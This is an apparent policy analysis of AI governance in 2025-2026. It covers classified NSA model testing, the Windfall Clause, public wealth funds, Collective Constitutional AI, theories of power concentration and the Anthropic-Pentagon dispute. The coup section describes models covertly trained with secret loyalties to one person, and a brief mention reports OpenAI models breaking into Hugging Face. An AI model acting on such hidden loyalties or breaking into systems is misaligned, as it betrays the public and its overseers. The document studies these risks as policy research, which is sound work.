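The administration has said little publicly about why it needs the secrecy, so its reasons have to be inferred. Publishing detailed tests of hacking ability could show attackers which methods the government fears most, and a developer who knew the questions could train a model to do well or badly on them. Some tests may draw on the NSA's knowledge of real networks. Companies also want protection for trade secrets in unreleased models, and the order requires the government to provide it.

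These are good reasons to classify test questions and the details of any flaws, but much weaker reasons to hide who reviews a model, what makes a company a trusted partner, or how officials define the models they cover. Secrecy also creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive information about models in federal systems could make those systems a target.

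In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposed a compromise. Its main criticism is that the NSA director has authority over both the standard and the judgment of whether a model meets it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. Under the proposal, existing government-funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and parts of MITRE, would check the evaluation standards, and NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. Federal agencies would keep the final decision. These centers have the advantage of not depending on AI companies for money. But they work for the agencies whose standards they would be checking, so they would be better at catching technical errors than at questioning what the NSA has chosen to test.

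### Does a security framing lower safety standards?

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, think that security arguments make AI less safe. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) starts with the history of nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, helped create the formal analysis of technological risk. In this tradition, a risk threshold is the level of exposure above which somebody must act to reduce the danger. For nuclear power, Starr suggested an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people. He held that in a democracy, experts should estimate a risk and society's representatives should decide how much is acceptable.

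The United States developed these methods during an arms race with the Soviet Union, so Khlaaf and West see no reason why a race with China should require weaker ones. They argue that AI companies and some AI safety organizations use that supposed race, along with speculation about human extinction, to set their own tolerances for risk. They say these groups also redefine engineering terms such as "red-teaming" so loosely that a system can seem to have passed a serious test. The armed forces would then adopt unreliable AI faster and adversaries would exploit its flaws, weakening the national security that the policy was meant to strengthen.

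Khlaaf and West's evidence is historical and conceptual, and mainly concerns military uses of AI. They don't measure how a standard changed after somebody invoked security. American policy since then allows a rough test, and the result depends on which danger officials had in mind. In early 2025 officials talked mostly about beating China and cut back safety policy, as Khlaaf and West would expect. In 2026 they worried that AI could break into American banks and utilities, and asked for more testing. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the June order and the memorandum on military AI that followed it as a turn to a more "cautious, custodial stance". The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI, but also for systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

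Security language can increase scrutiny of AI models when people fear cyberattacks, because an untested model then looks dangerous, but it can reduce scrutiny when they fear losing a race and see testing as a delay.

More scrutiny under Trump's order does not necessarily mean a higher standard. When a model reaches the order's threshold, nobody is obliged to reduce a risk. The developer receives a request for access, which it can refuse and still release the model. Because the benchmark is classified, outsiders cannot tell whether it is stricter than the tests CAISI was already running. Khlaaf and West's democratic objection, that technologists were deciding how much danger the public should accept, also still largely applies. Under the order, the head of an intelligence agency decides which models deserve attention and companies decide whether to cooperate, while Congress has no role.

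### Steering securitization

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, accepts that the security state will take a large role and asks how to limit the damage. Leicht argues that frontier models pose real threats and that governments will not tolerate everyone having access to them. Companies can offer only probable and temporary protection, such as an assurance that ways around a model's safeguards will be rare. An intelligence official or a frightened politician will want more. Governments can also get more, because AI depends on chips, data centers and enormous investments that the state can reach. Cryptography escaped government control in the 1990s largely because it needed none of these.

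In Leicht's account, a voluntary scheme is enough to begin the process, because developers cooperate for fear of something worse. Once the NSA has a model for several weeks, it can delay the release by responding slowly. Classification then strengthens the agencies' position, since only they can see the evidence and they can always claim that nobody else is qualified to judge it.

Leicht doesn't think opponents can stop this by arguing for openness in general, and instead proposes three ways to divide the power. Civilian agencies should stay involved, because Congress can oversee them more easily. Congress should pass a modest law soon, since laws written in a crisis tend to give more power to the president, as the PATRIOT Act did after the September 2001 attacks. And outside evaluators should become better at testing than the NSA, so the government has less reason to do all the work itself.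 Leicht points to the research groups METR and Redwood Research, which were chosen to investigate after OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

Events since Leicht wrote in early August have supported much of his diagnosis. The head of the intelligence community now leads the president's AI group. But events have also weakened his best example of civilian resilience. He cited CAISI's return to the discussions as proof that a competent office eventually gets invited back, but by November CAISI had no permanent head and had stopped publishing.

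The same events suggest that securitization was not bound to take any particular form. Sacks and his allies helped cut the review period from 90 days to 30, which Leicht treats as a marginal success. The order also rules out licensing, and the framework leaves open-weight models alone, although Leicht expected them to be among the first targets. Outright opponents of the security agencies won real concessions, at least when they had money and access to the president. Evaluators and civil society groups have much less of either, so Leicht's indirect approach suits them better than it suits Nvidia.

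## Sharing AI profits and giving the public a say

Carrick Flynn, who co-wrote CSET's 2020 paper on chip controls, also helped write the Windfall Clause, a proposal that AI companies make a binding promise to give away part of their profits if those profits ever become extraordinarily large. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) lists Open Philanthropy, CSET's main funder, among its funders, so the two proposals shared a year, an author and a funder. Within thirty months the US government had made chip controls a binding rule, but no company appears to have signed the Clause.

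Framing is only one possible reason for the difference. Another is that chip controls relied on powers the government already had, while the Clause asked companies to promise to give away sums larger than most national budgets. Proposals to give the public a say in AI won some support from AI companies, which paid for experiments and trained a model on the results but kept the final decision for themselves.

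### The Windfall Clause

O'Keefe and colleagues, including Dafoe, feared the concentration of wealth described in Dafoe's 2018 agenda. They added that the shareholders of a few dominant firms could turn money into political power. Their report defines a windfall as annual profits of at least about 1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. They thought such profits unlikely but possible, and wanted companies to commit themselves before any had a serious prospect of earning them. The 2018 agenda had made a similar point about timing.

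The report's illustrative schedule works like an income tax, with a higher rate on each successive band of profit. Its example is a firm that earns $5 trillion before tax in 2060, when the world economy produces $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

| Profits as a share of gross world product | Rate | The firm's profits in this band | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
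| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | None | $0 |
| **Total** | | **$5,000 billion** | **$488.12 billion** |

The firm would give away just under 10% of its profits that year. Apple, the most profitable technology company in 2018, earned about 0.06% of gross world product and would have owed nothing. A firm that earned exactly 1% of gross world product would give away 0.9% of its profits, because the 20% rate applies only to profits above that level.

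Shared equally among ten billion people, $488 billion comes to about $49 each, which would not replace anyone's wages. The report did not propose giving out all the money as cash, since some health programs appear to do more good per dollar. It did not specify who would distribute the money, but recommended that the distributors be effective, accountable, legitimate and acceptable to the companies. Its suggestions for making them legitimate included letting the public elect some of them and giving individuals a right to challenge their decisions in court.

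The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that studies public participation in technology, objected that the Clause acts too late. Its *Predistribution over Redistribution* describes a hypothetical future in which a few tens of thousands of employees control much of the world's output and allocate less than 2% of their company's profits among billions of people. Under the 2020 schedule, a firm would give that little only if its profits were below roughly 1.06% of gross world product, and a firm with larger profits would give more. The main objection still holds, because the Clause shares out money but doesn't change who controls the technology. O'Keefe and his co-authors acknowledged this and set the question of control aside.

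### Why a firm might sign, and what would hold it to its promise

A promise to give away half a trillion dollars a year can be cheap to make if the firm will probably never have to pay. In an earlier conference paper, *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) supposed that a firm had a 1% chance of earning enough by 2060 to owe $488 billion every year from then on. Discounted at 10% a year, because distant payments matter less to investors, those payments were worth about $65 billion in 2019. Multiplying by the 1% chance gives an expected cost of roughly $650 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave in cash that year. The paper discounted by multiplying by 0.9 for each year of delay. The more usual method, dividing by 1.1, gives about $1.1 billion, which a large technology company could still afford.

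In return, the firm might gain goodwill among customers and find it easier to recruit researchers who care about its ethics. It might also face less pressure for heavy taxation or nationalization. These benefits would begin when the firm signed, decades before any large payment.

A later technical report, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), found that the Clause might also make AI development safer. It used an existing mathematical model of an AI race in which companies can gain speed by neglecting safety. Sharing the prize narrows the gap between winning and losing, so companies have less reason to cut corners. When no company was clearly ahead, the report could often find a clause that raised every firm's expected payoff, and in theory some of these clauses guaranteed full safety. The model is simplified, but the result gives the Clause a safety argument that its inventors,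 who were mainly concerned with fairness, had not developed.

The bargain gets worse for companies as a windfall becomes more likely. If the chance in the 2019 example rose from 1% to 50%, the expected cost would rise from $650 million to more than $32 billion, even with payments still starting in 2060. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore called the project time-sensitive. By June 2026, Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) was describing OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that might soon be worth trillions of dollars. Such valuations don't mean profits will reach 1% of world output, but the companies with the best prospects have less reason to sign than they had in 2020.

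On enforcement, the 2020 report looked mainly at the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Directors there may give company money to charity if the gift serves the company and is reasonable in size. O'Keefe and colleagues argued that a court should judge the Clause by its expected cost at signing, not by what the company ends up owing decades later. They compared it to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when an earlier valuation had put the company at $100 million. The options eventually earned him more than $5.3 billion. That sum would have been absurd pay in 2005, but granting the options was a reasonable gamble.

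The promise would also have to be made to a party that could sue to enforce it. If the body that distributes the money took on duties in return, such as publicizing the gifts, the Clause would be an ordinary contract. American courts also enforce many pledges to charities even when the charity gives nothing in return. To prevent evasion, the contract could cover subsidiaries and parent companies and count the proceeds of any sale of the technology as profit.

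English law may offer weaker protection. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a post by a law student who shelved the project in 2023, argues that a company would often do better to break its promise. If it owes 10% of its profits but has only a 30% chance of losing in court, the expected cost of refusing to pay is 3% of profits plus legal fees. A judge might dismiss a future windfall as "remote speculation" and award very little. Courts also won't order a company to keep a promise it got nothing for, or to take back technology it has already sold to an innocent buyer. The post suggests pledging unique shares instead of cash and letting a panel of experts set damages, but doesn't call any of its remedies foolproof.

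Any firm that owed a large payment would by definition be one of the most powerful organizations in the world, and the 2020 report admits that it might bribe or threaten the people meant to enforce the contract. A state strong enough to resist such a firm could presumably also tax it. The report's answer was that the Clause needs only willing companies, not the political majority a tax requires, and that national taxes mostly benefit the country that collects them. The first half of that answer has held up poorly, because six years later politicians and companies were arguing about public ownership of AI shares, and no company was yet known to have made the voluntary promise.

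### From a global promise to national funds

The Future of Humanity Institute, where the co-authors worked, announced that they would discuss the proposal with OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a body of companies and nonprofits. OpenAI also helped fund the report, and O'Keefe went to work there. In late 2024 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, still called the Clause "a proposed mechanism".

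That institute had been working on a fund to receive the money. The Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust* describes a fund that would give everyone on earth a share and pay out income starting with the poorest. The institute then turned the project into a separate nonprofit, whose aims became more modest. IACC's *Adrian Brown*, a profile of the nonprofit's chief executive, calls the Windfall Trust a "policy accelerator" that helps governments prepare for lost jobs, concentrated wealth and a shrinking tax base. The trust has published a catalogue of policies, and its *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* observes that few policymakers are developing specific responses. The trust has found sponsors for research and advice, which puts it at level 1, but none for a worldwide fund.

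AI companies have put forward plans of their own. Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework, as Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* summarizes it, matches policies to three levels of American unemployment:

- At about 5%, roughly the present level, the government would open investment accounts for children, young adults and workers whose jobs AI threatens. The accounts would include shares in AI companies, and workers could draw on them while changing careers. Wage insurance would compensate people who had to take lower-paid work.
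- At about 10%, unemployment benefits would last longer and start automatically.
- Above historical peaks, payments would come to resemble a universal basic income, and taxes would shift from labor toward consumption, capital gains and the use of AI.

Anthropic would also support slowing AI development if workers lost jobs faster than the economy could adjust, provided the slowdown applied to every company. The Windfall Trust objects that the government would pay for nearly all of these measures, while Anthropic's contribution would come later and is vague. It suggests that Anthropic could show it is serious by sharing equity with the public when it sells stock, which the company had not promised to do.

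OpenAI has gone further toward public ownership, at least in its proposals. According to the American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds*, OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in April 2026 that would give Americans a direct share in AI's growth, and reports suggested that it might donate some of its own stock to start one. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the intelligence age* presents outside projects that the company appears to support, including a comparison of employee ownership, pension funds and social wealth funds. These programs are also at level 1. The companies pay for research on sharing the gains, but the sharing itself depends on others acting.

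Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced in June 2026, would make profit sharing compulsory by imposing a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. The fund would pay dividends and support housing and other public needs, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, his Senate office justifies the tax by arguing that AI draws on "the collective knowledge of humanity". *Democratising AI* (2023), a paper that treats profit sharing as a distinct kind of democratization, had similarly described it as compensation for the human work in training data.

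Unlike the Windfall Clause, the bill would also give the government some control over companies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms*, a seven-member commission would manage the shares, and the government would gain votes and seats on company boards. The service adds that companies or their shareholders might challenge the law as unconstitutional. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by the end of its current term in January 2027.

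Trump has shown interest in a different arrangement, which Axios describes as voluntary stakes that would give the government a direct cut. His administration held talks with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a government stake in the company. A 2% stake in a company worth $3 trillion would be worth $60 billion, or about $175 per American, while the $7 trillion fund in Sanders's announcement would come to about $20,000 per American. Axios points out that a government holding such shares would profit from helping the companies grow, which could make it a less reliable regulator.

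It is unclear whether Trump's version would share profits with the public. His executive order of February 2025 called for a national wealth fund to promote the country's "long-term financial health and international leadership". The administration has since taken shares in more than a dozen companies, partly by using the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defense. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, the speakers wonder whether such stakes are meant to secure supply chains or to start a fund for households. They also suggest that Altman may want government allies or contracts. Security law may help the government acquire a stake in OpenAI without settling who receives the income.

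The intended beneficiaries have also changed since 2020. The Windfall Clause was meant to benefit humanity, and the paper proposing it lists payments across borders among its main advantages over a tax. Sanders's bill, Trump's stakes, OpenAI's fund and Anthropic's accounts are all for Americans. Buzan and Wæver expected claims on behalf of the whole world to have more trouble finding an audience than claims on behalf of a nation. They were writing about threats, but the same seems to be true of proposals to share AI profits.

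### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic tried to let the public choose a language model's principles. They built on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for training a model to prefer answers that fit a written list of principles, called a constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the two organizations replaced the existing constitution, written by Anthropic's staff, with one drawn from public input.

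The organizers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, and screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements. The organizers supplied 21 statements to start the discussion, and participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organizers then removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and demands that training could not meet, such as one that the AI report illegal activity. This left 275 statements.

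To avoid simply adopting the majority's view, the researchers used a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. A statement's score was the share of the first group likely to agree multiplied by the share of the second:

score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed, the score would be 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If everyone in the first group agreed but only 40% of the second did, the score would be 0.40, even if the first group was much larger. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. The cutoff was 0.723, so a statement scoring 0.72 would have narrowly missed.

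About half the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid. The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitution.

The public's model showed less social bias than the other model in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability. The two did about equally well in language and mathematics, and human raters found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other refused to answer. The public's model reflected Americans' political opinions less well, by two to three percentage points across the political spectrum. The researchers think this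 is because it more often declined to give an opinion, in keeping with the public's request for impartiality.

These results show that the public's choices changed the model, but they do not show how faithfully the model followed those choices. Huang and colleagues did not measure this directly, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had yet to investigate how closely such models follow a particular principle. The sample was also small and American, and Huang's team made many decisions that affected the result, from choosing the first statements to rewording the final ones.

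*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis, presents the experiment as a route to more democratic AI but raises concerns about majority rule. The consensus measure partly addresses these concerns because either of the two groups could block a statement, but it does not give this protection to a minority too small or scattered for the software to identify as a group.

The experiment gave the public no lasting authority. In March 2024 Anthropic announced that it had added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its commercial models. The participants could not vote on which of their principles the company adopted or reverse its choice.

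### Democratic Inputs and later public deliberation

In May 2023, OpenAI launched Democratic Inputs to AI, a program offering ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI systems should follow. Nearly a thousand teams applied. The winners' methods included group discussions by video and software that drafted statements to represent every sizeable group in a population. OpenAI said at the outset that the results would not bind it, at least for the time being. The grants totaled $1 million, compared with the $55 million that launched CSET.

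OpenAI continued the work in January 2024, when it announced a team to build a regular process for collecting public input. In August 2025 it published a survey of about a thousand people around the world and changed some passages of its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. As at Anthropic, public views influenced a real product, but the company chose the questions and decided which answers to accept.

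Governments have occasionally gone further. In 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry invited people at random by text message, and about 450 of them met online to discuss how to deal with fraud and false information, including scams made with AI. That summer the legislature passed an anti-fraud law with new duties for advertising platforms. Audrey Tang, who was the minister when the assembly met, has credited it with shaping the measures. The assembly counts as level 2 because an official body ran it, and some of what the participants wanted arguably reached level 3. But no law requires Taiwan to consult an assembly about AI again. Belgium also held a panel on AI in 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the European Union. The panel's 60 members were randomly chosen residents, and their conclusions were advisory.

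The United Nations has given governments, rather than the public, a permanent forum on AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to governments and other interested parties, and a scientific panel to inform it. Both deal only with non-military AI. Their sponsors won an official remit for the question of which countries get a say, a matter of legitimacy, without relying on military concerns.

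### What the proposals lacked

The table grades the proposals by the commitments made to them, so a bill or a conversation with the president doesn't count.

| Proposal | Highest level | Security argument | Who would bear the main cost | Body with a mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | 1 | Minor | AI companies | None |
| Windfall Trust | 1 | Minor | Donors now; AI companies for a fund | None for a worldwide fund |
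| Companies' economic programs | 1 | Minor | Companies for research; mostly taxpayers for benefits | Congress |
| Public wealth fund for AI | 1, through OpenAI's work | Some, in Trump's version | AI shareholders | Congress, for a compulsory fund |
| Democratic Inputs and Collective Constitutional AI | 1 | None | AI companies | The companies themselves |
| Taiwan's assembly | 2, arguably 3 for its results | Fraud and false information | Government and platforms | Digital ministry |
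| UN Global Dialogue | 2 | None; excludes military AI | Member states | General Assembly |

The Windfall Clause could have been defended on national security grounds. O'Keefe and colleagues wrote in 2019 that sudden mass unemployment could provoke a destabilizing public reaction, and cited research linking youth unemployment to terrorism. They also thought that sharing profits across borders might reduce hostile competition between countries. But they gave these points only a few sentences and based the proposal on fairness and the common good.

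A stronger security case might have attracted a defense-adjacent think tank, but it would not have produced a company willing to pay, and the Clause was designed to work without a government that could force companies to. Congress could tax AI companies to finance the wealth funds, but it has not agreed to. The lack of a payer therefore explains more about these proposals than the weak security case does, though a frightened legislature might have been more willing to find a payer.

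Money was a much smaller obstacle to public participation. Collecting votes from a thousand people costs very little for an AI company, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were willing to pay for it. But the companies would also have had to give up control over their products. Framing AI as a security issue does not obviously make that easier. Trump's testing order lets developers decide when to release their models, whereas a binding public vote would take some decisions away from them.

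## Concentration of power, restated as a security threat

Profit sharing and public votes would spread power that AI companies already hold. Other researchers worry that AI could give a few people far more power, or take power away from humans altogether. Two papers from early 2025 start from nearly the same premise, but one describes a slow, unplanned process and the other describes a coup. If a security framing attracts sponsors, the paper about coups should have attracted more of them.

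### Harm without an attacker or an accident

Writers on AI risk often divide it into misuse, in which somebody uses a system to do harm, and accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this leaves out structural risk, which arises when a technology changes people's situation and incentives. They suggested asking how much would change if one person had behaved differently. Removing a malicious user prevents the misuse, and a more careful engineer may prevent the accident, but replacing any one person leaves a structural risk about as large.

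Nuclear deterrence is one of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples. A nuclear power hesitates to attack another because the victim could strike back. Suppose AI could analyze surveillance data well enough to track the submarines and missiles a country keeps to retaliate. A government that might lose those weapons in a first strike would be under pressure to escalate early in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. The resulting war might involve no malfunction, misuse or autonomous weapons, yet AI would have made it more likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe left open how plausible this is.

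Defense officials would readily see this example as their concern, and the article appeared in *Lawfare*, an outlet that covers national security law. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also gave the examples of monopoly, the replacement of workers and the loss of privacy, which can arise in the same way but are not clearly a defense ministry's responsibility. They wanted social scientists and historians to join the engineers and ethicists already working on AI policy. They also wanted countries to develop shared rules, since a company or country acting alone often can't change the structure it competes in.

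### Two ways to lose control of institutions

Dafoe's 2018 agenda listed four sources of catastrophe. One was "robust totalitarianism", in which leaders could use surveillance, manipulation and autonomous weapons to take power from the public. Another was that competition could erode values, as everyone repeatedly gives up something they care about to keep pace with rivals. The two 2025 papers develop these ideas separately.

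*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because people can vote and choose what to buy. A less visible reason, which it suggests may matter more, is that these systems can't run without human work and thought. Companies need workers, whose wages make them customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Once AI does this work better and more cheaply, these systems no longer need people.

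This can happen without anyone plotting it. Companies that insist on human oversight lose business to companies that don't, and governments face similar pressure from foreign rivals. Institutions that no longer depend on people then drift away from what people want. The drift spreads, because a company enriched by AI can lobby for looser rules and use them to grow richer. Eventually people can no longer influence events or command resources, perhaps not even enough to feed themselves.

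Kulveit and colleagues compare the future state to countries that live on oil revenue and so have less reason to listen to their citizens. The comparison suggests that wealth funds and other plans to share AI's profits could prevent poverty and still leave people politically weaker. If a government collects the profits and hands them out, citizens depend on it for income, and it no longer needs their taxes.

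*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios like those in *Gradual Disempowerment* assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people steadily lose influence. Anyone who expects mass unemployment to provoke a political reaction strong enough to stop the process will doubt that assumption. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that restraint is expensive, so countries that practice it may fall behind those that don't.

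In April 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published *AI-Enabled Coups*, which does have culprits. The likeliest are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects, and the report holds that they could succeed even in an established democracy. It gives three reasons why advanced AI would help them:

1. Loyal workers. Anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers and officials, who may refuse. A leader could replace them with AI systems built to obey one person.
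2. Secret loyalties. Somebody inside an AI company could train a model to serve that person's interests covertly. If the army and the civil service later adopted the model, the loyalty would come with it.
3. Exclusive access. A small group could keep the best systems to itself and use them to design weapons, plan strategy and break into computers.

The first reason also appears in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which describes how security forces restrain a government because they can refuse orders or let it fall, and how automation weakens both restraints. The papers differ on whether anyone has to intend the outcome, and their recommendations differ as a result.

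| | *Gradual Disempowerment* | *AI-Enabled Coups* |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the harm | Companies, states and individuals following their own incentives | A few people seizing power |
| What to look for | A rising AI share of the economy; laws too complex for people to understand; major decisions made mostly by AI | Hidden loyalties in a model; one group with sole access to the best systems |
| Main measures | Track human influence; tax AI revenue; require human oversight; make democratic processes faster and more representative | Audit models for hidden loyalties; train them to refuse to help with coups; share access among several groups; let no one person command enough military AI to stage a coup |
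| Who could start | Legislatures, coordinating across borders | An AI company or a government purchasing office |

Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more money a limit costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it. They say nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar can't promise that their proposals will work either, but a company could start auditing its training data, as they propose, without waiting for a treaty.

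### Which argument found money

Philanthropists were paying for work on concentrated power before either paper appeared, so the coup report can't have created the interest in this subject. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute offered up to $4 million through a call for proposals, *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, and went on to fund 13 projects. The call warned of tyrannical governments, corporate monopolies, and a world with no human in charge, and it invited proposals on income redistribution. One grant pays for investigative reporting on AI companies' lobbying and campaign contributions. Another funds guidance on when American antitrust agencies should take national security into account.

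The coup report does seem to have influenced later funding calls. Forethought's *Expression of interest (power concentration)*, open until February 2026, offered money and expert help to people working on "extreme power concentration or AI-enabled coups". Forethought had also published the coup report, so it was extending its own program. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed in July 2026, is better evidence because the sponsor is independent. Longview expected typical grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year. Its account of the danger closely follows the coup report, with sections on exclusive access, models loyal to one person, and the loss of employees and soldiers who might object.

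Longview's call also covers the slower danger, as one of twelve priority areas. Under "political economy", Longview asks for research on falling wages, mass unemployment, and governments whose income no longer depends on their citizens (the oil-state argument again). But it justifies this research by saying that a society that handles these problems badly is more open to despotism. The sponsor, not the authors, has thus turned a structural problem into a contributing cause of a threat.

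The gradual argument has less support when it isn't restated as a security threat. *Gradual disempowerment* (Fenwick, 2025) explained it for 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization. This explanation may bring people into the field, but it isn't a grant. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP* includes the question of how people can stay in control and empowered as they delegate more to AI. No legislature or government office appears to have taken up the paper's full set of measures.

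Work on structural problems that involve no attacker can still raise large sums. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* pays for research on risks that emerge when many parties' AI agents interact, even if each agent is safe by itself. ARIA is a British government research agency, and one of Kulveit's co-authors worked there. The call is more about the behavior of AI agents than about democracy, so the research it funds is only related to concentration of power. Humanity AI, a pooled fund of American philanthropies, announced more than $18 million in May 2026 for work on AI and the public good, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). Neither funder needed the threat of a coup to justify its spending, and both sums exceed the Future of Life Institute's $4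 million.

Among funders concerned with extreme risks, then, the coup framing probably did better, though all this money is for research, which is level 1. Anthropic has also adopted something like the coup report's rule for models. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, it tells them to refuse to help anyone seize illegitimate power, on the grounds that such seizures used to need many people's cooperation. That reasoning is much older than the coup report, so Anthropic may not have taken it from the report.

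Reputation and timing explain little of the difference. Both groups were well connected. Kulveit's co-authors include established machine learning academics, and Dafoe thanked Hadshar, among others, for help with the 2018 agenda. The papers appeared three months apart. Later events did favor the coup report, because a public quarrel about military AI broke out before Longview's call.

Concreteness matters more than having a culprit. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, caused by many agents, and without a single defining event. Much of the work to manage it would have to happen late, as AI spreads through society and people need help meeting their basic needs. Longview wanted proposals that address a specific mechanism and produce something useful within months. Unlike a plan to realign the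 economy, a test for hidden loyalties easily meets those criteria. An equally specific proposal about taxes might have done as well as one about coups. But naming a culprit helps make a danger specific, so the two explanations can't be fully separated.

This is also weak evidence of translation, because different people wrote the two papers and the coup report asks for different measures. The report looks more like a second theory built on a shared premise than the first theory restated in security terms.

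### When the usual sponsor is a suspect

It is harder to get government help against the risk that generals, intelligence chiefs or a president will misuse AI than against a foreign army, because these officials run the bodies that normally pay for security work. AI companies are also poor candidates to fund it, since the coup report lists their leaders among the likely perpetrators. This may be why the money came from private foundations, even though the report's subject is as threatening as any in AI policy.

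Accepting help from a security agency could also worsen the problem. An agency that inspects models for hidden loyalties would need deep access to them, which it could use to insert loyalties of its own. Longview warns applicants that tools for checking a model's integrity could become tools for state control over training. Leicht's worry about intelligence agencies gaining power through model testing is especially relevant here. Kulveit and colleagues describe a more general problem in which people use one institution to restrain another and end up more dependent on the first.

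A securitizing move is usually a bid for exceptional powers to defend the state. Here, the public's ability to control its government and its largest companies is under threat, and exceptional powers are a large part of the danger. The remedies are mostly ordinary constitutional ones, such as divided authority and outside inspection. A defense ministry might well support some of them, since it doesn't want a contractor's hidden instructions in its weapons, but it has much less reason to support limits on itself.

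### Anthropic and the Pentagon

That conflict of interest became public in 2026. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring companies that sell AI models to the Pentagon to accept "any lawful use" of them. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance inside the United States, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). By late February the Pentagon had given the company an ultimatum. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) discusses the Defense Production Act, which the government might use to force the company to comply.

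The Pentagon instead designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might let someone sabotage or subvert government systems. BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans* reports that it also ended the company's contract and told federal agencies to cut ties. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because forcing a company to supply its model implies that the military needs it, while the designation implies that using it would be unsafe.

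The Pentagon argued that its guidelines already prohibited both uses that worried Anthropic, so the company's terms added only a private veto. According to WCBM, a senior defense official told Reuters that overly strict contract limits could "threaten military missions" and that the armed forces needed flexible access to keep up with China, Russia and changes in drone warfare. There is also a democratic argument for the government's side, since voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and a supplier that decides which military operations may use its model itself holds considerable power.

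Anthropic feared loopholes in the guidelines, and Hegseth's order gave it some reason to. The Arms Control Association notes that the order implied the department would reconsider its earlier restraints. "Lawful" is also a weak limit where legislators haven't yet written the relevant law. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, took the dispute as proof that somebody must rein in the Pentagon's use of AI. In principle, both sides could have accepted Congress setting the limits.

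In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

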